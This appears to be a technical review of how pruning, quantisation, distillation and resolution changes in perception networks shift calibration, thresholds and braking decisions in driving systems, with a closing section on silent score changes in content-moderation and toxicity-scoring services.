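Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, pruned a VideoMAEv2-Base network trained to predict collisions from dashcam videos. The network has 86 million parameters and gives one score per clip of 16 frames, which covers just under two seconds. Zhou trained it on 316 videos from the Nexar collection, in which half the videos lead up to a collision or near-collision. The dangerous test clips end 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event, so they don't show the collision itself.

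The network has 12 blocks. Each block's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each small piece of video separately, has 3,072 hidden units. To rank the units, Zhou multiplied each unit's activation by the gradient of the collision logit with respect to that activation. The product approximates how much the logit would change if the unit returned zero. Zhou then set the lowest-ranked units in every block to zero and, without retraining the network, tested it on 485 other videos.

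| Units kept | AUC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at new threshold | Standard deviation of logits | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 2.51 | 0.158 | 0.069 |
| 80% | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 1.85 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 0.753 | 0.575 | 0.677 | 0.84 | 0.236 | 0.064 |
| 30% | 0.641 | 0.551 | 0.593 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.416 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.12 | 0.071 | 0.034 |

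Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous clips and the share of harmless clips that the network classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. With half the units kept, AUC fell by only 0.04, but balanced accuracy at the old threshold of 0.5 lost nearly two thirds of its margin over guessing. Zhou then chose a new threshold on 110 validation videos and applied it unchanged to the test videos. This recovered about three quarters of the lost balanced accuracy, so most of the drop came from the outdated threshold.

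Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the pruned network mostly missed dangerous clips or mostly raised false alarms. A network that caught 20% of the dangerous clips and cleared 95% of the harmless ones would score 0.575, and so would one that caught 95% and cleared 20%. The first would rarely warn a driver, while the second would do so almost constantly.

Which units were removed also mattered a great deal. When Zhou removed half of them at random, AUC fell to 0.529, although the network kept as many units as the carefully pruned one. Checking only the interface and network size would not distinguish the two.

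### Platt scaling

The standard deviation of the logits fell to a third, coincidentally the same factor as in the earlier threshold calculation. But shrinkage alone can't explain the loss at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and dividing a logit by 3 doesn't change its sign. The logits must also have shifted up or down. Two made-up clips show the difference between shrinking and shifting.

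| Step | Logit and score before a collision | Logit and score of a harmless clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.5 (0.82) | −1.5 (0.18) |
| Divided by 3 | 0.5 (0.62) | −0.5 (0.38) |
| Then lowered by 0.8 | −0.3 (0.43) | −1.3 (0.21) |
| After Platt scaling with $a = 3$, $b = 2.4$ | 1.5 (0.82) | −1.5 (0.18) |

After the second step, both clips are still on the correct side of 0.5. After the third, the network would give no warning before the collision, even though it still ranks the two clips correctly.

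Platt scaling corrects both changes. It replaces the score by

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma(az + b),$$

where $z$ is the logit, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, and $a$ and $b$ two numbers that one fits to labelled validation data, so that the new scores match how often the event really occurred. The factor $a$ reverses the shrinkage and $b$ the shift. Temperature scaling has no $b$, so it could not have restored Zhou's decisions at 0.5.

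With half the units kept, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.236 to 0.064, about the same as the complete network's error after the same scaling. Like temperature scaling, it leaves AUC unchanged as long as $a$ is positive, so it can't reverse the 0.04 drop in AUC from pruning.

The experiment covers one network and one collection of videos. The pruning saved no time because the computer still carried out all the multiplications by zero. In a separate test, Zhou merged nearly identical pieces of neighbouring frames, which cut the processing time per clip from 12.7 to 7.2 milliseconds. Average precision fell only from 0.748 to 0.744, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.032. Zhou fitted a new output layer to the compressed network for this test, so the result doesn't show how the network would have performed with the old layer and threshold.

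### Low calibration error without any skill

With 20% of its units left, the network ranked clips worse than chance (AUC 0.416). Yet its raw calibration error was 0.071, less than half that of the complete network. After Platt scaling, it had the lowest calibration error of all the versions in the table.

Its calibration error was probably low because it gave nearly every clip the same score. Near a score of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.12 in the logits corresponds to only about 0.03 in the scores. If half the clips are dangerous, a component that returned 0.5 for every clip would have a calibration error of zero, and one whose scores were all close to 0.5 would have an error close to zero.

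Calibration error is informative only alongside a measure of ranking such as AUC. An engineer who monitored only calibration error would reject the network that kept half its units, which mainly needed a new threshold, and accept the one that kept a fifth, even though no threshold could make it usable. Even mild pruning unexpectedly lowered calibration error, from 0.158 to 0.106 with 80% of the units kept. Perhaps the complete network was overconfident and pruning shrank its logits slightly, which worked like temperature scaling.

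### Calibration after quantisation

Quantisation, too, can improve or worsen calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In nearly 40% of about 20,000 tests with 8-bit models, calibration error was lower than in the original model. In 8.5%, accuracy improved as well.

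In other cases calibration became much worse. Among 8-bit models that had lost little accuracy, calibration error rose by 49% for those trained on LAION, a large, noisy web dataset. It rose by 98% when post-training quantisation also covered the text encoder. The old logit scale no longer suited the new similarities, though this had little effect on accuracy. Quantisation-aware training avoided most of this, and its average calibration error was 5% below the original's.

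Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that quantisation dampens overconfidence in models trained on carefully selected data. This doesn't fit all of their results, because the models trained on WIT, one such dataset, were already underconfident before quantisation. Engineers can't yet predict from the training data alone which way quantisation will shift a particular network's calibration.

As with Zhou's pruned network, a simple correction helped. Bouguerra and colleagues refitted only the logit scale of each model, using 1,000 captioned images. The average calibration error of the fully quantised models then fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. This comparison favours the quantised models, because the originals kept the scale from their first training. Refitting with a well-curated set of captioned images gave clearly better calibration than refitting with a noisy one, but about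 the same accuracy.

Quantisation also changed which images the models got wrong, and rescaling the logits cannot reverse that. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.9% on artificially corrupted images, such as those with added noise or blur, but fell slightly on sketches and other unusual renderings. The simplest 8-bit method widened the accuracy gap between animals in typical and unexpected surroundings by 2.6 percentage points, and 4-bit weights widened it by 12.5 points. Detection of pedestrians in unusual places might suffer similarly, though these were classification tests, and Bouguerra and colleagues simulated the quantisation instead of running the models on 8-bit hardware.

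Similar evidence comes from language models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models. Calibration could fluctuate considerably while accuracy remained stable.

### Fewer false detections, more misses

Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, studied detectors for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. They trained a large network, YOLOv8-L, on 70,000 images from the BDD100K driving collection. They also trained two versions of YOLOv8-S, a network a quarter of its size, one with distillation and one without. After training, they converted all three networks to 8-bit integers.

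| Detector | AP, before → after | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 0.595 → 0.456 | 0.718 → 0.546 | 0.554 → 0.416 |
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.533 → 0.502 | 0.633 → 0.653 | 0.480 → 0.421 |
| Small network, distilled | 0.532 → 0.502 | 0.716 → 0.748 | 0.483 → 0.423 |

*Results before and after conversion to 8-bit integers.*

The large network lost almost a quarter of its AP, while the small ones lost about 6%. Karjol and Hanna emphasise that the distilled 8-bit detector has a 44% lower share of false detections than the large 8-bit one, but that is a weak baseline because quantisation had already badly degraded the large network. Replacing the original large detector with the distilled 8-bit version would reduce the share of false detections only from 28% to 25%, and would raise the share of missed objects from 45% to 58%.

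Quantisation gave both small networks fewer false detections and more misses. Lower scores with an unchanged threshold would have this effect, and in that case lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed objects. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AP also fell. Karjol and Hanna say that distillation transfers "calibration", but they mean precision and did not measure calibration error.

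A single training setting made as much difference as the distillation itself. Karjol and Hanna's training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}},$$

where the first term penalises disagreement with the labels, the second disagreement with the teacher's softened probabilities, and the third differences between the two networks' internal values. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 8-bit student had a precision of 0.748. With $\alpha = 1$, it had 0.653, the same as without a teacher. Recall was practically identical, and AP differed by less than 0.01. Two suppliers could therefore deliver students of the same teacher, with the same architecture and nearly the same AP, and one would give false detections 38% more often than the other.

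### Restored coverage and its price

As described under conformal prediction, a new cut-off restores the guarantee for any compressed network, but the sets of possible labels may become very large. To measure how much set size depends on the pruning method, Shihab and colleagues removed half the weights of a language model by four methods and recalibrated each version. Coverage was about 90% with every method on each of three tasks, but the set sizes differed.

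Calibration-preserving pruning, which Shihab and colleagues propose, starts from an existing pruning method and tries to spare the weights that most influence the nonconformity scores. For each weight $\theta_j$ it adds the term

$$\theta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{2}\right]$$

to the usual measure of importance, where $s$ is the nonconformity score of the correct label. In the 14-label task mentioned earlier, this reduced the average set from 11.2 labels to 9.0 with one base method and from 10.1 to 8.6 with another. With the first, accuracy also fell, from 31.0% to 29.5%. Much of the benefit came simply from using labelled examples to choose the weights, because an ordinary method that did the same reached 9.2 labels and was more accurate.

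The name "calibration-preserving" could mislead an engineer, because the 90% comes from the recalibration, not the pruning. In a vehicle, larger sets would probably include both "pedestrian" and "something harmless" more often, so the safety logic would call its fallback more often.

### Old thresholds in fog and at night

A threshold can become outdated even if the network doesn't change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested this on an unmodified YOLOv8x detector, with thresholds chosen to keep the share of missed objects below 20%. With a single threshold for all bad weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. The study reports no such failure for rain, snow or sand. With a threshold from clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night.

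Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back to the limit, but at night they let through between 43 and 117 false detections per image. At ten images a second, the example vehicle would have to handle hundreds of non-existent objects every second. In fog, rain, snow and sand, there were far fewer false detections, between 1.6 and 6.2 per image.

The detector also never reported 11–18% of the objects, even with the threshold at 0.001. Lowering the threshold further or applying Platt scaling cannot help with these objects, because they have no score to correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also summarises two earlier studies with similar findings. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector on artificially foggy street scenes and cut its calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) tested a detector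 on images from a different collection than its training images. At its chosen threshold, only 13% of its detections were false, but it missed 58% of the objects.

Even a good recalibration may become inaccurate when the weather changes. The study trained a second model to estimate, from the detector's outputs, the probability that each box contains a real object. On new images from the same collection as its training data, its calibration error was about 0.1 percentage points. In fog, however, 17% of the boxes it gave a probability near 9% contained real objects. Safety logic that ignored boxes below 9% would therefore discard more real objects than its designer intended.

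A compressed network can also be used in bad weather, and the effects of compression and weather may add up. Karjol and Hanna leave the breakdown by weather and light to future work, so the loss at night could be much larger than their averages suggest.

### Rules and constants have no logits

Platt scaling still works in a formal sense if the stand-in is a hand-written rule whose outcomes are encoded as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Suppose a rule examines 1,000 clusters of lidar points. It accepts 100, of which 80 are pedestrians, and rejects 900, of which 45 are pedestrians. With $a = 4.33$ and $b = -2.94$, the scores become 0.80 and 0.05, which are perfectly calibrated on these data.

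But the example vehicle would then never brake, because 0.80 is below its threshold of 0.9. It would slow down and call its fallback for all 100 accepted clusters, which is at least reasonable for a rule that is wrong one time in five. It would still ignore the 45 rejected pedestrians. To make it respond to them, the engineer would have to lower the fallback threshold to 0.05, and the vehicle would then slow down for all 1,000 clusters. Zhou could search for a better threshold because the pruned network's scores still varied, but this rule gives only two scores, and every threshold between them has the same effect.

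A rule often calculates a more detailed number, such as the height of the cluster, before it makes its decision. If the programmer passes that number on, Platt scaling can turn it into a graded score, provided that larger values mean a pedestrian is more likely. Height would be a poor choice because vans are taller than pedestrians, but closeness to a typical person's height might work.

If a stand-in gives every object the same confidence score, Platt scaling can only replace that score with another constant, the overall share of reported objects that are real. The result is calibrated but useless, an extreme case of the network with 20% of its units. If the stand-in returns an empty list, there are no scores to rescale. If it returns the ground truth, every reported object is real, so the fit would push the scores as close to 1 as possible.

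The size of the measured changes doesn't apply to a hand-written rule either. A pruned or quantised network keeps most of the original's structure, and a distilled student has at least learned from the original's outputs. A rule has neither connection to the detector, so it will probably disagree with it on many more objects. Zhou's loss of 0.04 in AUC therefore can't be used to estimate the loss from a rule.

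### From scores to driving

Even for compressed networks, these measurements don't show what a vehicle would do. Zhou's AUC is an average over clips that end 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before the event. A network that detected the danger at 0.5 seconds but not at 1.5 might lose little on this average, yet at 50 km/h its warning would come almost 14 metres later. Karjol and Hanna's recall of 0.42 comes from single images, so the misses could be distant cars that the detector would find a moment later, or pedestrians that it would miss until the vehicle reached them. The recordings are also fixed, so the car in a dashcam video drives on at the same speed regardless of when the network gives a warning.

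## Experiments that measure the downstream decision

Researchers can learn more about driving from recorded images by passing both components' detections through the same decision rule and comparing the resulting actions. This shows which detector errors change the decision. Researchers who did this found that the more accurate component often led to the worse decision.

### Decision value

Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on each image at two resolutions, usually 320 and 640 pixels. The higher resolution takes longer (19 milliseconds per image instead of 13 on a small onboard computer) and finds more objects. Both versions used an operating threshold of 0.25. A fixed decision rule $\pi$ turned each list of detections into an action, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ scored the action against the true scene $s$. If $z_{\text{low}}$ and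 $z_{\text{high}}$ are the two lists, the decision value of the higher resolution is

$$V = \mathcal{L}\bigl(\pi(z_{\text{low}}), s\bigr) - \mathcal{L}\bigl(\pi(z_{\text{high}}), s\bigr).$$

The value is positive if the higher resolution improved the decision, negative if it made the decision worse, and zero if both lists lead to the same action, even if one list contains many more objects.

The main decision rule was a simple braking controller. It estimates each object's position on the road from the camera image and considers only objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide ahead of the car. It then calculates the deceleration needed to stop two metres behind the most urgent one. Below 1 m/s² the car keeps its speed, from 1 to 3.5 m/s² it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and above that it brakes hard, at 6 m/s². The same calculation with the annotated objects gives the deceleration $a^*$ that the scene really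 requires. For a commanded deceleration $a$ and a previous command $a_{\text{prev}}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (a^*-a)_+^2 + 0.12\,(a-a^*)_+^2 + 0.02\,|a-a_{\text{prev}}| + 6\cdot\mathbb{1}[a^*-a \ge 8],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Braking too little therefore costs about eight times as much as braking too much by the same amount, and a very large shortfall costs 6 extra.

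In one frame from nuScenes, the detector misses a bus at the low resolution and finds it at the high one. At the high resolution, the position estimate wrongly puts the bus inside the corridor, so the car brakes at 6 m/s² when it should keep its speed. With $a^* = 0$ and $a_{\text{prev}} = 0$, the loss is $0.12 \times 6^2 + 0.02 \times 6 = 4.44$. At the low resolution, the car keeps its speed and the loss is zero, so the decision value is −4.44, as Pham and Ho report.

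In another frame, the high resolution again detects a bus that the low resolution missed, but this bus is actually in the corridor, and the car is right to slow down. If the scene required braking at 2.5 m/s² (an invented figure), the loss would fall from 6.25 to 0.05, a decision value of +6.2. On a measure of detection accuracy, the higher resolution would gain one more detected bus in both frames.

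### How often better detection led to worse decisions

Pham and Ho repeated the comparison with other decision rules and on three more datasets of recorded drives (KITTI, nuPlan and NAVSIM). The rules included a trajectory controller that can also steer around obstacles, a learned planner, and PDM-Closed, a published planner. Among the frames where the higher resolution changed the loss, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62%, depending on the setting.

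| Recordings and decision rule | Frames with a changed loss | Share of these made worse | Change in total loss at the higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 of 3,376 | 40% | −16% |
| nuScenes, 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 47% | −1% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, learned planner | 1,612 of 2,655 | 49% | −2% |
| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34% | −52% |
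| KITTI, trajectory controller, 512 against 640 pixels | 266 of 8,008 | 54% | +1% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed | 45 of 1,440 | 44% | −10% |

The opposite change, from 640 to 320 pixels, would save computation. In the first row, it would leave the loss unchanged in 92% of frames, increase it in about 165 frames and reduce it in about 108, and the total loss would rise by about a fifth. On KITTI, the loss would stay the same in 74% of frames, but the total would more than double. A component that uses less computation can therefore make driving considerably worse even if it does no harm on most inputs.

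The higher resolution can worsen a decision because the detector also reports more objects that aren't there. In one analysis, Pham and Ho gave every correctly detected object in nuScenes its true position. Of the frames where the higher resolution worsened the braking decision, 76% had a new false detection that the controller reacted to, and 6% had a newly detected important object that the lower resolution missed. In the frames where it improved the decision, the figures were 29% and 62%.

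When Pham and Ho replaced a detector with one of nearly equal recall, the new one worsened 45.5% of the changed braking decisions in one pair of detectors and 52.4% in another. A share near 50% would be expected if neither detector were better. Three clear upgrades still worsened between 40.7% and 44.2% of the changed decisions. Even an ordinary model update that raises average accuracy can therefore introduce many new braking errors while it corrects old ones.

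The share of changed decisions that got worse doesn't measure how serious the errors are, though. On KITTI, the higher resolution worsened a third of the changed braking decisions, but the added loss was only 17% of the loss it removed elsewhere. On all 850 nuScenes scenes, loss fell by 1% overall, but the direction of the effect is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. The eight most influential scenes were all at night, and removing just one of them would change the overall reduction from 1% to 9%.

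The controller also requires the car to be able to stop behind a moving vehicle ahead. When Pham and Ho assumed instead that the vehicle ahead might brake at 4 m/s², the higher resolution reduced the loss by 7% (interval 3% to 11%), but it still worsened 47% of the decisions it changed.

### Separate thresholds, repeated detections and true positions

Using the same threshold of 0.25 for both resolutions may seem unfair. On nuScenes, precision at that threshold was 0.58 at the high resolution and 0.65 at the low one, so the high-resolution detector may have produced too many detections. In Zhou's pruned collision predictor, a new threshold recovered most of the lost balanced accuracy.

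Pham and Ho therefore tried separate thresholds. They first raised the high-resolution version's threshold until both versions reported the same number of objects, which increased the high-resolution version's precision to 0.76. The share of changed braking decisions that got worse fell only from 39.6% to 36.2%. Choosing each threshold for the best balance of precision and recall gave 37.0%. They also tried all 25 combinations of thresholds between 0.15 and 0.55, and the lowest share in any nuScenes setting was 24.4%.

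Separate thresholds helped more on nuPlan, where the share fell from 44% to 26% for PDM-Closed, but that result is based on only 35 changed decisions. In most settings, separate thresholds reduced the problem slightly at best. A threshold can correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low, but the two versions also disagreed about which objects were present.

Many false detections last only a moment, and the example vehicle's three-frame counter can filter these out. Pham and Ho tested a similar filter on KITTI. It passed on an object only if the detector had also reported it in the two previous frames. This removed 26–32% of all detections and added 0.2 seconds of delay, but changed the share of worsened decisions by at most 6.8 percentage points.

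When Pham and Ho gave correctly detected KITTI objects their true positions in the comparison of 320 and 640 pixels, the share of worsened decisions fell from 48% to 3% for the trajectory controller, but only from 34% to 25% for the braking controller. Much of the harm to the trajectory controller therefore came from the code that estimates distances from a single camera image. This effect might be smaller in a vehicle with lidar, though false detections could still cause unnecessary braking.

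### Which frames the change affects

If a cheaper detector worsens 5% of braking decisions, an engineer would want to know which ones. Average accuracy can't identify them, and even the detection errors in a particular frame predict them poorly. Pham and Ho measured the improvement in detection on each frame in four ways, including the reduction in missed objects, and checked whether each measure had the same sign as the decision value in frames where neither was zero. The signs disagreed in 25–33% of these frames for braking on nuScenes and in 50–51% for the learned planner, about as often as expected by chance.

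The learned planner's result is harder to interpret as a safety problem because its loss measures the distance from the human driver's path, and a different path may be just as safe. But the comparison shows that the important frames depend on the decision rule. In 79 frames, the higher resolution changed the loss for both the braking controller and the planner, and in 40 of these it helped one and harmed the other. A list of critical frames made for one vehicle's software may therefore be of little use for another's.

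Pham and Ho also trained a model to predict the decision value from the low-resolution detections, so that the vehicle could use low-resolution detection by default and run higher-resolution detection only where it was likely to help. On 228 test scenes, running higher-resolution detection on the fifth of frames the model selected removed 12.7% of the braking loss, compared with 27.9% for a perfect selection. When the same kind of model was trained to predict the reduction in missed objects instead, its selection removed only 0.8%.

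This advantage is less reliable than it looks, because a single scene accounted for 59% of it. It also didn't carry over between cities, as models trained on drives in Boston were no better than random selection in Singapore, and vice versa.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared one detector at 512 and 960 pixels, using the same braking controller. On nuScenes, both resolutions led to the same command in 97.7% of all frames, but in only 82.7% of frames that required braking for an object 40 to 60 metres away. The overall disagreement of 2.3% seems small, since shifting the image by a single pixel changed the command in about 1% of frames across three sets of recordings. But most frames require no braking, and they dominate the overall figure.

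### Whole drives

Decision value covers a single decision and keeps everything before and after it fixed. To test whether it predicts longer outcomes, Pham and Ho ran short closed-loop simulations that branched off from recorded nuPlan drives. The safety loss over eight seconds changed in 70 cases. The direction of the change matched the decision value in 57% of them, with an interval from 40% to 73%. Because that interval includes 50%, the decision value may have had no predictive power here.

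Pham and colleagues tested the braking controller over complete routes in CARLA. They chose 155 routes on which other road users force the car to brake, and ran each three times with different traffic. A separate program steered and set the target speed without any information about other road users, so the car slowed for them only when the braking controller intervened. They used the simulator's true positions to determine when braking was necessary.

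One method in the comparison uses the controller to choose which parts of the image to process at higher resolution. It first runs the detector on a small version of the image, then adds imaginary objects at different positions and checks where one would change the braking command. It reruns the detector at higher resolution only on those parts of the image and on any detections that currently make the car brake. On average, it processed 8% as many pixels as the full camera image contains.

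| Perception | Missed braking episodes per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image, 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| Whole image, 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Whole image, 1,600 pixels wide | 0.32 | 4.77 | 1.3% |
| Selected parts at higher resolution | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |
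| True positions | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The full image had 24 times as many pixels as the smallest one. With the full image, the car missed about a quarter fewer braking episodes but braked hard without reason 12% more often. Pham and colleagues report significance only for comparisons with their own selective method, so the increase in unnecessary braking could be due to chance. The selective method led to significantly less frequent unnecessary hard braking than every whole-image version, and significantly fewer missed braking episodes than the 320- and 512-pixel versions.

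The selective method did better than the 960-pixel version, even though it is meant to reproduce that version's commands with less computation. Tests on recorded drives suggest that this is because it searches less of the image, which leaves fewer opportunities for false detections. When Pham and colleagues restricted the 960-pixel detector to the same parts of the image, it became nearly as precise as the selective method on two of three sets of recordings. On the recorded drives, however, the selective method also missed slightly more of the necessary braking than the 960-pixel version.

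The zeros in the last row follow from the definitions, because the same controller and the same true positions determine which braking is necessary. They show how a ground-truth stand-in would perform in this test, but not how any real detector would. The collision figures are hardly more informative, because each camera version had only two to eight preventable collisions in 465 runs, and braking alone could not have prevented most collisions on these routes.

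The simulator also applied each command in the same step as the image that led to it, so a slower detector didn't delay the command. A deployed vehicle would track objects over time and might slow down before it had to brake, which could prevent many of the errors in the table. Both studies have the same lead author and use the same simple controller, so they support each other less than studies from two independent groups would.

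### When retraining the downstream model doesn't help

The decision rule stayed the same in all of these experiments. If the downstream part is a learned model, engineers can retrain it on the new component's output, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that this may not solve the problem. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better by its own measure but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after that model is retrained.

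Let $v$ be the upstream model, $w$ the retrained downstream model and $\ell$ the downstream loss. Three other downstream models serve as comparisons. The best possible one, whatever upstream information it uses, is $w^*$. The best one that must work with the output of $v$ is $w^\dagger$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the best of these that also belongs to the type the engineers use, such as linear classifiers. Wu and colleagues divide the expected excess loss into three parts:

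$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

If an update to $v$ makes the downstream model worse, at least one of these parts must have grown:

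- The upstream error grows if the new output lacks information that the downstream task needs. A network that becomes better at telling cats from dogs may lose the differences between breeds of dog.
- The approximation error grows if the information is still there but the downstream model can't use it. A linear classifier, for instance, can't follow a curved boundary between two classes.
- The estimation error grows if the downstream model could use the new output but would need more training examples to learn how.

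Errors from several upstream models can also cancel each other out. If a downstream model learns to rely on this, correcting only one upstream model can make the downstream model worse.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on KITTI with a system that estimates distances from two cameras and uses them to detect cars and pedestrians. The upstream model predicts disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. With an illustrative constant of 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes its estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is only 8 pixels, and the same error can change the estimate by 7 metres.

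The old upstream model had learned to minimise errors in distance, so its training gave more weight to faraway points. The new one minimised errors in disparity and reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. It was more accurate than the old model within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that. Wu and colleagues then retrained two types of detector on the output of each upstream model.

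| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians within 20 m | Pedestrians within 20 m, trained only on that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.9 → 38.8 | 34.4 → 27.6 | 30.5 → 34.2 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.6 → 32.8 | 43.0 → 43.1 | 44.1 → 46.1 |

*Average precision in per cent with the old → new disparity model.*

Both car detectors became slightly worse, probably because most cars in the recordings are far away, where the new distances are less accurate. If so, the upstream error increased. Wu and colleagues give only one result for each combination, so drops of about one point could be due to chance in training. Using the true disparities, which give much better distances, raised average precision for cars to 68.1 and 55.5.

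The seven-point drop for pedestrians is more surprising, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. The training data, however, included pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noisier shapes of distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new disparity model than with the old one. To benefit from the more accurate distances, engineers would therefore have had to retrain the pedestrian detector on different data.

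## Observations of deployed systems and accident investigations

Few public cases outside the laboratory involve exactly a deterministic stand-in for a learned model, and each case below illustrates only one part of the mechanism. Together they show that such failures happen, but not how often. If a vehicle brakes slightly later after an update and hits nobody, the manufacturer has nothing to report and may not know about the delay.

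### Scoring services that change behind the same interface

Many websites send users' comments to an outside service, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as harassment or violence. The website then applies its own rules to publish the comment, hide it or pass it to a human moderator. The work is divided as in the example vehicle, except that the provider can replace the network at any time without the customer changing any code.

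OpenAI tells customers in the guide to its moderation models that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". A customer who chose a threshold of 0.8 last year must therefore check whether it still blocks the same comments.

API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* explains how users of its gateway software can set their own score cut-off for each category. By default, the software uses the yes-or-no flag that OpenAI returns with the scores. The default is probably safer during an upgrade, because OpenAI can adjust the rule behind its flag but not a cut-off in a customer's settings.

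Customers may also misunderstand the scores. OpenAI's guide describes them as the model's confidence. The forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes older wording that also told users not to interpret them as probabilities. However, *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for its software wrapper for the service, describes them as calibrated probability scores. A programmer who had only that documentation might calculate a threshold directly from how harmful each type of error would be, which works only if the scores are calibrated.

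The same service also contains a small deterministic stand-in. Several categories, including hate and harassment, work only for text, and the service returns a score of 0 for them when a customer sends an image alone. A hateful slogan posted as a picture therefore gets the lowest possible hate score, and a rule that compares scores with a threshold would let it through. To distinguish a measured 0 from a placeholder, a program has to check a separate field in the response that lists the types of input each score covers.

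### Old texts with new scores

Measuring a silent change requires scoring the same inputs before and after it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, made this comparison for the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a text is. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, which was published with Perspective's scores for the sentences and for their opening parts, called prompts. In February 2023, they sent the same texts to the service again.

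| Measure | Published scores (before September 2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic" | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of all prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues give 49% in their text. A website that hid everything scoring above 0.5 would have hidden just over half as many of these prompts in 2023 as in 2020, without changing its own rules.

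About 10,000 prompts moved from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 moved the other way. Each of those 232 had scored lower than each of the 10,000 and now scored higher. The ranking had therefore changed, so no new threshold could restore every old decision. Since nearly all the prompts that crossed 0.5 moved down, a lower threshold would probably have restored most of the old decisions.

The way the creators selected the sentences may explain part of the fall. They took equal numbers from each quarter of the old score range, although highly toxic sentences are presumably rare on the web. The top quarter would then include many sentences that the old model had rated too high, and any new model with different mistakes would rate these lower.

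But scores also fell for texts that nobody had selected in this way. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had appeared only a few months earlier. Its developers measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt, taking the highest score for each prompt, and averaging those scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, the result fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained such a large difference. The service's maintainers say they cannot notify users of every update.

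The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 models for toxicity as they were added over several months, and had kept the original scores. Rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for only 13 models, but this produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The share fell because HELM had originally scored the model with an older version of Perspective than it used for the models ranked near it, not because the model had become less toxic.

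Mixing versions of a scoring service can mislead even within a single test. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the published prompt scores while scoring new continuations with the current version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, the models appeared more toxic, especially after toxic prompts. This is probably because the toxic group no longer included the milder prompts that the old version had labeled toxic.

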